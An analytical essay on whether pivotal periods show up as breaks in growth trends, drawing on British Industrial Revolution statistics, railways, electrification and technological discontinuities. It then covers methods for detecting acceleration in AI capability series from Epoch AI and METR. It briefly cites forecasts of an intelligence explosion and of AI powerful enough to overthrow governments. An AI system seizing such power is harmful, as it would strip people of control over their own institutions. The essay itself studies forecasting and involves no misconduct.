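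In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and settled on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. This is weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since he gave the outcome about twice the probability Christiano did, and it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics rather than the order of output doublings.

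### A break without a jump

Christiano's definition allows much faster growth than the word "slow" suggests. Suppose world output follows the feedback equation with φ = 2, so that it doubles whenever the time left before the final date halves. The four-year doubling runs from eight years to four years before that date, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before it. Growth that would formally reach infinity therefore counts as a slow takeoff, and the same is true for any φ above 1 and up to 3.

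A continuous change can also decide the outcome. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, they pulled out a control rod in small steps. The radiation rose and levelled off after each step until the last, when it kept rising, even though that step was no larger than the others. Yudkowsky has used this reactor as an analogy for an intelligence explosion, but it supports Christiano's side equally well, because neither the rod's position nor the radiation level ever jumped.

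The feedback table shows how long such a change can stay hidden. Suppose a decision about how to organise research determines whether φ is 0.9 or 1.1. After ten years, the level of technology differs by 5 percent between the two cases, which is too little for most measurements to detect. After a century, it is 840 times as high in one case as in the other. The decision is pivotal and eventually breaks the trend, but an analyst looking at data from the first decade would report that technology was on trend.

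Christiano's recent forecasts show that believing in gradual takeoff is no reason to feel safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

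People who disagree about the break can also agree about much of what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Both thought either figure was high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

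The third view has more trouble with disasters that people prevent. If a period is pivotal because its leaders avoid a catastrophe, the trend would have broken only if they had failed. In October 1962 the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The crisis came during the fastest doubling of world output on Christiano's list, which took 15 years and ended in 1975, and it left no visible mark on that growth.

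## How past technological revolutions look in the data

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, so it could easily be invisible in yearly growth figures. The British Industrial Revolution is a fairer test of whether pivotal periods break the trend, because it lasted decades and few people doubt that it changed the world.

### Slow growth among famous inventions

For a long time, the figures seemed to show that Britain's growth had clearly accelerated. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that by the early nineteenth century total output was growing by about 3 percent a year and industrial output by about 4 percent, both faster than ever before.

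Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, put industrial growth about a third below earlier estimates. Historians broadly agreed on the size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century, so slower growth before then implied a higher starting point. For example, output that grows by 3 percent a year for 60 years starts at 17 percent of its final level, while output that grows by 2 percent starts at 30 percent. Harley's index implied that British industry in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as large as historians had thought.

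The economic historian Nicholas Crafts reached similar conclusions about the whole economy. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* gives his estimates of growth in national product per head as 0.31 percent a year from 1700 to 1760 and 0.35 percent from 1780 to 1801. At either rate, income per person takes about two centuries to double. The spinning jenny and James Watt's steam engine arrived between these two periods, yet growth hardly changed. Crafts and Harley (1992) restated their view in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, finding a strong effect on income per person only from the second quarter of the nineteenth century.

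Steam engines were too rare to matter much at first. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) reports about 35,000 steam horsepower in Britain in 1800, 160,000 in 1830, 1.7 million in 1870 and 9.65 million in 1907. Steam power therefore doubled every 12 to 15 years for over a century, which is close to a steady exponential. But it added less than 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker before 1830, and 0.24 points between 1830 and 1860. Crafts cites Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine.

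A small industry can grow quickly for decades before it moves the national total. Suppose that a new industry makes up 2 percent of an economy and grows by 7 percent a year, while everything else grows by 0.5 percent. The whole economy then grows by about 0.6 percent. After 25 years it grows by 1.1 percent, and after 50 years by 2.6 percent, because the new industry has become almost a third of output. An analyst who looked only at the total would report that growth had quadrupled, although neither part of the economy had changed its pace. (The example ignores prices, which usually fall in a fast-growing industry and hold back its share.)

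### Berg and Hudson's reply

The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson thought that this research had lost sight of the industrial revolution itself. In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990), they first questioned the quality of the data. Crafts relied on tables of occupations compiled largely from burial records, which seldom give the work of women and children, though both were a growing part of the industrial workforce. One of the compilers had warned that the figures for large groups such as industry and agriculture could be wrong by as much as 60 percent. The output series left out several industries, including engineering and chemicals, and new products are hard to measure in national accounts because they have no earlier price to compare with.

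Later research supported part of this complaint. Crafts's *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* raised the estimated growth rate of output per industrial worker, because historians had discovered that industry already employed many more people in the mid-eighteenth century than earlier estimates had assumed. This meant that fewer workers joined later, so more of the growth in output must have come from each worker producing more. The new estimates of growth were still lower than those published before the 1980s, and Crafts's *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021) still describes a gradual acceleration instead of a take-off.

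Berg and Hudson also argued that, even if his figures were accurate, Crafts was wrong to identify the Industrial Revolution with a sharp change in the national growth rate. British output of woollen cloth, for example, rose by 150 percent over the eighteenth century, or 0.9 percent a year, which looks like slow progress with old methods. But Yorkshire's share rose from around 20 to around 60 percent, so its output must have grown about 7.5-fold while the rest of the country's rose by only about a quarter. The national total doesn't show that Yorkshire had reorganised its production, credit and trade.

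In Crafts's comparison of seven European countries, only Britain and Hungary had a prolonged rise in the trend growth of industrial production as they industrialised. Germany and Russia did not, although other evidence suggests that they changed quickly and profoundly. Either the data are very poor or a country can industrialise without a visible break in its industrial growth. In both cases, pivotal periods are hard to recognise from national growth figures.

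Still, the figures for Yorkshire's wool also measure growth, so the example mostly shows that a region can boom without the boom being visible in the national total. Berg and Hudson's evidence on working life is more of a challenge to growth accounting. Factory owners tried new forms of discipline on women and children first, and the effects of that don't appear in any measure of output.

### Looking for the break

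Statisticians have searched for the break with formal tests. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted straight lines to yearly estimates from 1270 to 1913 on a logarithmic scale, with the slope changing at a few dates. The table shows the last change in each series.

| Series | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
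| Industrial output | 0.67% | 2.66% | 1781 |
| Total output | 0.60% | 2.04% | 1781 |
| Industrial output per person | 0.63% | 1.62% | 1822 |
| Total output per person | 0.27% | 1.03% | 1822 |

Growth rose about three- to fourfold in three of the four series, so the Industrial Revolution broke the trend. But output per person broke from its trend four decades after total output did, because the population was also growing quickly.

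Growth in output per person had also accelerated earlier, from 0.03 percent a year before 1663 to 0.84 percent a year between 1663 and 1707. It then slowed to 0.27 percent. The 1663 acceleration was the largest in the record, proportionally, and came a century before Watt's engine. Crafts and Mills connect it with expanding foreign trade and the growth of London.

The dates are somewhat uncertain. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, guided by historians' accounts, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. An earlier study, which used the same estimates extended with modern data, allowed two breaks and placed them in 1582 and 1853.

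Crafts and Mills also tried a method that lets the trend bend freely. Output varied so much from year to year that this method could not rule out, at the usual level of confidence, zero trend growth even after the Industrial Revolution. They consider this conclusion wrong and prefer the straight segments, which give much narrower margins of error, partly because that method assumes the true trend consists of straight segments.

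Another dispute was over whether economic shocks had lasting effects. David Greasley and Les Oxley argued that output normally returns to its trend after a slump or boom, but that in British industry between 1780 and 1851 such shocks had permanent effects, which they thought set the Industrial Revolution apart. Crafts and Mills also found no clear return to trend in those years when they used a straight trend line, but they did find one when they fitted a curved trend to the years after 1781. On that curve, industrial growth peaked at about 3 percent a year in 1842 and then slowed, so part of the acceleration was temporary.

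### Productivity since 1250

Output can rise because people work more or use more machines, so economists also estimate productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour, land and capital. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, did this for England from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model uses only wages and population:

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, a that of productivity and l that of the labour force, and φ is a constant. The number α measures how much wages fall when more people work the same land. The estimate of α comes from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. The changes in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s give a value of 0.70. If the population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must therefore have risen by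 a factor of 2^0.7, or about 62 percent.

England's wages and population in the 1630s were almost the same as in 1300, which suggests that productivity grew little in between. After that, both rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated when productivity growth changed, allowing for one break between 1550 and 1800, and found that the most likely date was 1600. Their simple model gives a 73 percent chance that growth began before the 1680s, and so before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which many economists have credited with starting growth by securing property rights.

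In their preferred model, productivity did not grow before 1600. It grew by 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent per decade, still only about half a percent a year, from 1810 to 1860.

The size of the second acceleration depends heavily on the model.

| Model | Growth per decade from 1600 | Growth per decade from 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 3% | 16% |
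| With capital, and land becoming less important | 2% | 5% |

Before steam, most energy came from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which need land. Coal use in England and Wales rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1850, so the economy could expand without more fields and forests. In the preferred model this is a change in the structure of the economy, while in the simpler ones it is productivity growth. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the choice between them determines whether the break looks dramatic or mild.

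Bouscasse and colleagues also fixed the date of the second break in advance, at 1810, so their results can't show when growth accelerated. An earlier draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* started the faster period in 1770 and put growth at 3 percent per decade before that date and 6 percent after. The finding that growth began around 1600 is firmer. Hanson treats the change from farming to industry as a single step in world output, but in England it looks like several smaller steps spread over two centuries.

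### What people noticed at the time

Nobody in 1800 could look up Britain's economic growth rate. The first census took place in 1801, and economists reconstructed national output only much later. Even a modern statistical office would have struggled to detect the faster growth that began in 1822. In the model by Crafts and Mills, output per person typically moves by about 5.5 percent a year for reasons other than its trend. The 1822 break added about three quarters of a percentage point to annual growth, so the extra growth took about seven years to add up to the size of one such movement.

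Wages would have been misleading too. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising, because the population was growing so fast.

People at the time noticed the machines. Berg and Hudson quote the magistrate Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1806 that nobody could contemplate the previous thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". In 1820 the mill owner Robert Owen described an enormous increase in productive power over the previous half century, but admitted that nobody had the data to estimate it accurately. He also thought that working people had become poorer.

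Colquhoun and Owen recognised a revolution in manufacturing well before income per person broke from its trend. They were right, but their testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because historians quote the observers whose excitement turned out to be justified.

### Two percent a year in the United States

The American record is much smoother. US income per person has grown steadily since 1870, averaging about 2 percent a year, as the economist Charles Jones has pointed out. It rose about 17-fold between 1870 and 2014. Income fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression, but rose above its earlier trend during the Second World War. Electric power, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived without a lasting change in the growth rate.

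The steady trend in income since the 1870s is the best evidence for the view that the present doesn't stand out. Every generation since then has lived through major inventions, yet an economist who extended the past trend would have forecast income better than one who expected the latest invention to change it.

The inventions could still have had an effect even though total growth stayed steady. Jones and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. This fits a feedback exponent below 1, where adding researchers makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. If so, each new technology, such as electricity, may have kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have fallen.

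### The electric motor

In his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David explained why electric power took so long to show up in productivity. Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. It took until around 1920 for their share to reach about half.

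A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. Gains were large once each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and the old factories still worked. As Crafts notes, the main productivity gains came only in the 1920s.

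David was writing about computers as much as motors. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and David suggested that people needed to wait. Later estimates reported by Crafts show that computers were already raising productivity. Information technology added 0.61 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1974 and 1990, or about 10 percent over the whole period, while growth from other sources was weak.

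Because of this delay, the lack of a break in the trend is poor evidence that a new technology is unimportant. By 1900 the electric motor had barely affected the statistics, but the important choices about factory design still lay ahead. The delay explanation is easy to misuse, since people can say of any disappointing technology that its effects are just late. David avoids this problem by naming something countable that was missing: redesigned factories.

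### America without railways

Robert Fogel tried to measure a technology's importance without using growth rates at all. His 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, examined the common belief that railways had been indispensable. Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 with no railways, where boats and wagons had to carry the same goods. He called the extra cost the social saving of the railways:

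social saving = (p_W − p_R) · q_R

Here p_W is the price of transport by water, p_R the price by rail and q_R the quantity that the railways carried. If the railways moved 100 million tons at $2 a ton and boats would have charged $3, the social saving is $100 million. The formula tends to overstate the loss from having no railways, because people would have sent fewer goods at the higher price. Fogel also counted less obvious costs of water transport, such as keeping larger stocks for the winter, when canals froze. He allowed for about 5,000 miles of new canals that Americans could have dug if there had been no railways.

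Fogel concluded that the loss from doing without railroads would have been less than 5 percent of the national product. If income per person grows 2 percent a year, 5 percent is about two and a half years' growth. Crafts reports a smaller estimate by Gary Hawke for England and Wales in 1850, of £9.7 million in an economy of £523 million, or just under 2 percent.

Critics, including David, objected mainly that the calculation changes the cost of transport but holds the rest of the economy fixed. Cheap transport lets factories serve larger markets, which can make mass production worthwhile and encourage further inventions. If so, an America without railways would have had different industries and cities by 1890, and its losses might have been much larger than the extra cost of freight. Canals might also have become crowded and expensive if they had carried all the railways' goods.

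Crafts also points out that Fogel assumed the money spent on railways would have earned just as much elsewhere. In British data, cheaper rail transport alone added 0.05 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1830 and 1860. Steam's full contribution, including the investment in engines and railways, was 0.24 points. The truth probably lies between the two figures, because some of that money would have been invested well elsewhere.

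Fogel's method fits the definition of a pivotal period better than any growth rate does, because it compares two possible histories. But one of those histories has no railways, an outcome nobody in 1830 could have chosen. The decisions people could make were where to build railways, who would own them and how much public land the companies received. A small social saving therefore suggests that the economy had a good substitute for railways, but it doesn't show how much depended on those decisions.

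### Sudden jumps in 38 technologies

Economy-wide figures average over thousands of products, so they may hide sudden changes in a single technology. The research group AI Impacts looked for such changes in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020).

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a trend rises in a straight line, the size of a jump is

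(x₁ − x₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

where x₀ and x₁ are the old and new values, t₀ and t₁ their dates, and r the earlier gain per year. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later it reached 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, they made the same comparison with growth rates.

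*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) classifies a jump as large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and the table lists them with details from the paper.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | What followed |
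|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Taller pyramids for a century, then no new record for almost 4,000 years |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | It lost money, and nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | It failed after about a month |
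| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Lasting fast contact between the continents |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Little military effect |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes eventually replaced ocean liners |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | A very busy bridge |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 | A new kind of war became possible |
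| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Warning times fell from hours to minutes |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Several better materials within a year or so |

Only about half of these events mattered much. Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles transformed war, and the second transatlantic cable and the transatlantic flight changed how people communicated and travelled. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship but never filled its holds, though it did lay the second cable in 1866. Cyrus Field had kept raising money for a cable through years of failure, and Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years.

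Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not cause a clear jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, because treatment had already been improving quickly. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the records are too poor to be sure. The printing press caused no clear jump in the number of books, but it cut the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43, which counts as a trend break by the definition used here.

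Transatlantic flight also shows how smooth progress can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could not fly far. Planes improved in both speed and range over the next 16 years. When they could first fly the 1,600 miles across the ocean, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Someone tracking the range of planes, rather than only Atlantic crossing records, could have seen the jump coming.

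The size of a jump also depends on the curve chosen. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but the size of British warships had grown more like a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Large robust jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so this can't be the rate for technology in general. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* checked 50 technologies and found 12 apparent big jumps. Its guess that closer study would confirm a third of these gives a rate of 8 percent. A reply to the post suggested that even this was too high.

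Jumps tended to come with new growth rates. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, but it is little guide to whether the technology will matter.

### Where the cases fall

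The next table sorts the main cases by whether they were on trend and whether they were pivotal. The judgments about which periods were pivotal are much less certain than those about trends, because they depend on what people could have done differently rather than on data.

| Case | On or off trend | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| British Industrial Revolution | Off trend: total output from about 1781, output per person from about 1822 | Unclear |
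| US railways up to 1890 | On trend for income per person | Probably not for national income, if Fogel is right |
| US electrification | On trend for income per person, off trend for factory productivity in the 1920s | No good evidence that it was |
| Nuclear weapons in the 1940s | On trend for US income per person over the long run, far off trend for explosive power | Very likely |
| *Great Eastern* | Far off trend, with no lasting change in growth | No |

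The Industrial Revolution is the best evidence that pivotal periods break the trend. Its consequences were enormous, but it is hard to say how much they depended on choices made at the time. Productivity had been growing since about 1600, and Britain in 1800 would have been almost as rich without Watt's steam engine. Different laws or wars might have stopped industrialization, but none of these growth studies tests that.

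Nuclear weapons are the best case for the view that a period can be both on trend and pivotal. Within a few years, governments had to decide whether to use the bomb, whether to share control of it and how many to build. Different decisions could have led to nuclear war. American income per person nevertheless stayed on its long-run trend.

Explosive power did leave its trend, but AI Impacts found a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress in more than half of the trends it examined. If a break in any series is enough, nearly every period has one, including the year of the steamship *Great Eastern*. The claim that pivotal periods break the trend is informative only if its supporters choose the series beforehand.

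People picked all these cases because they already knew the outcomes, which makes the cases weaker evidence. The Industrial Revolution is famous because its growth lasted. Other long bursts of growth faded, including those in ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch Republic. A merchant living through any of them could have pointed to fast growth and new techniques, and might well have concluded that the old trend was gone for good. An English economist in 1707 with perfect data would have seen 44 years of growth at 0.84 percent a year, after centuries near zero, just before growth slowed by two thirds.

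Hindsight can also make us undercount pivotal periods. A decade in which people narrowly avoided a disaster may look ordinary now because the disaster didn't happen. A fairer test would be to choose decades at random and ask historians what people at the time could have changed.

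## How to detect a change of trend while it is happening

Crafts and Mills could date Britain's acceleration to 1781 because they had more than a century of later figures. Anyone asking whether a trend is changing now has only a few data points from after the possible break, and each may be off by as much as the change itself. AI is a good example because companies release new models every few weeks and researchers have built two long data series that track what the models can do.

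### The capabilities index

A single test can't track AI progress for long. GPT-2 was far better than OpenAI's first GPT model, but both would score zero on a test of research-level mathematics. Recent models all get nearly full marks on older tests of common sense. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score that a model should get on a test:

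score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. On a test with a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39 percent and a model at 150 should score 59 percent. On an equally difficult test with an α of 0.21, they should score 25 and 72 percent.

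Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from a large table of scores. No model has taken every test, but models can be compared indirectly. If GPT-4 and Claude took one test, and Claude and Gemini took another, Claude's results allow a comparison between GPT-4 and Gemini. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the index to rise in a straight line.

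A single index score doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software tests. The index covers only what its tests measure. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Companies can also train a model for particular tests, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges, and the model's score then overstates what it can do elsewhere.

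### The time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the other series in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long the successful attempts took. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much sooner than a person would.

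Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. Individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

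The measure also has a ceiling, because a model that passes nearly every task gives little information about how much further it could go. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful.

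A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon may be harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

By METR's earlier figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled about every eight months in the first period and every four months in the second. The first period falls almost entirely within the easy stretch. If Fithian is right, ability grew even more slowly then than the horizon suggests, so correcting for this would make the later acceleration larger.

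### Fitting one line or two

Epoch AI looked for a break in its index with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It began with 149 models and kept only those that set a new record when they came out, which left 17 points. It then fitted a single straight line to them, and after that a pair of lines that meet at an unknown date T:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

The last term is zero before T, so the index rises by b points a year before the break and by b + c afterwards. The analysis fitted the best pair of lines for each of 5,000 possible break dates and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

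Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone is no evidence of a break. Statisticians correct for this by adding a penalty for every number that the analyst is free to choose:

AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k
BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of points and k is the number of free choices. A lower AIC or BIC is better. The single line has two free choices, a starting level and a slope. The pair of lines has four, since it adds a second slope and the date when the slope changes. In Epoch's data, adding the second line lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which implies that it removed about 42 percent of the squared error.

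Epoch converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who initially gave a break a 10 percent chance should raise that to about 39 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent should raise it to 85 percent. This is decent evidence, but far from conclusive. The Bayes factor also slightly overstates the evidence, because an analyst who can choose among thousands of dates will often find one that fits well by luck, and the penalty for one extra free choice doesn't fully correct for this.

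To measure the uncertainty, Epoch drew thousands of new datasets at random from the original one and repeated the calculation on each. The speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold in the middle 90 percent of results, and the date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

The usual explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of them on 12 September 2024, a few weeks after the end of that range. The mismatch may arise because the lines are required to meet. By Epoch AI's separate estimates, the record has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 points a year with other models. If reasoning models also brought a sudden jump of 3 points in September, the steeper line would start 3 points above the old one. That gap shrinks by 8 points for each year the lines are extended back,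 so they would meet about four and a half months earlier, in late April.

### How soon a break can show

The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which also tested how quickly such a method could detect an acceleration. In real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year (about 8 and 16 points on the present index's scale). They had decided to count only an increase of at least a doubling as an acceleration, so this 1.95-fold increase narrowly failed their test. The threshold is strict because estimates scatter around the true value, so it will miss about half of all true doublings.

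They also tried the method on simulated models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date and then rose faster. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the tests and added noise. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of speed two to three months after it began. When they simulated progress with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

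That false alarm rate makes any single alarm much weaker evidence. Suppose a real doubling occurs in one of every ten such periods and the method always detects it. In a hundred periods there would be 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so only 23 percent of alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

A change of trend takes time to detect. Suppose the index has been rising by 8 points a year and starts to rise by 16. After three months, it is only 2 points above the old line. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro, the top model in its 2025 data, a 90 percent interval about 7 points wide, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 points. The first new model could therefore easily be that far above the line by chance.

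Later models are more informative because the gap keeps growing. If each score has a typical error of s points, and models come out t₁, t₂ and so on years after the break, the estimate of the extra yearly growth has a typical error of

s / √(t₁² + t₂² + …)

The table shows how long it takes until the extra growth of 8 points a year is at least twice this error, a common standard for taking a result seriously.

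| Typical error of a score | A new record every month | A new record every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 points | 5 months | 6 months |
| 4 points | 8 months | 12 months |

Epoch's 17 records in four years are close to the right-hand column. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old line and the date of the break exactly, so real delays would be longer. With many models, the delay is proportional to s^(2/3), so eight times as much noise makes the delay four times as long. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, it was 4.1 times as long. The size of the speed-up affected the delay much less in their simulations than this calculation implies.

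Small changes are far harder to detect. With errors of 2 points and a new record every three months, it would take 18 months to detect a 25 percent speed-up and more than four years to detect a 5 percent one. An intelligence explosion that started as slowly as in Tadepalli's central case could therefore be well under way before it showed in the index. Investigators can detect a change sooner by examining research inside the companies, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026.

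### Choosing between curves

Fitting two straight lines to the data can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. If progress speeds up a little every year, the fit will still show a break near the middle of the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight curves, including a straight line, lines with a break, an exponential and a hyperbola.

It judged the curves by how well they forecast. The analyst fits each curve to the data up to some date, for example June 2024, and measures how far its forecasts miss the models released over the next six months. Then the analyst adds one more model to the data and repeats the test. Bending a curve to match accidents in the past doesn't improve its forecasts, because the accidents don't recur.

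Epoch applied the test to its index, to METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), to an index of mathematics tests, and to WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. On the first three, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the test did not show what kind of growth followed the change. On WeirdML, a single straight line made the best forecasts.

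Fitting the winning pair of lines required treating reasoning models as a separate group, which no forecaster could have done in June 2024 because those models didn't exist yet. The comparison is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that a forecaster would have chosen the right curve at the time.

WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have not trained for those conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up. The other three series consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by trial and error. They also include many of the same models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements, and the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

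### The S-curve forecast of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve as well as an exponential. They used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found that the S-curve had already passed its midpoint, on 6 June 2025.

The best models had horizons of about 90 to 110 minutes around that date. The fitted curve's midpoint is half its ceiling, so it levels off at about 200 minutes.

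The result depends on how errors are measured. The S-curve was fitted by minimising the squared error in minutes, while METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10 percent adds about 260 to the total squared error. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 0.04 minutes, so a curve that puts it ten times too high adds only 0.13. The fit in minutes almost ignores the early models and follows the last few, which happened to lie close to a straight line. The S-curve's average squared error in minutes was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not tried to minimise that error.

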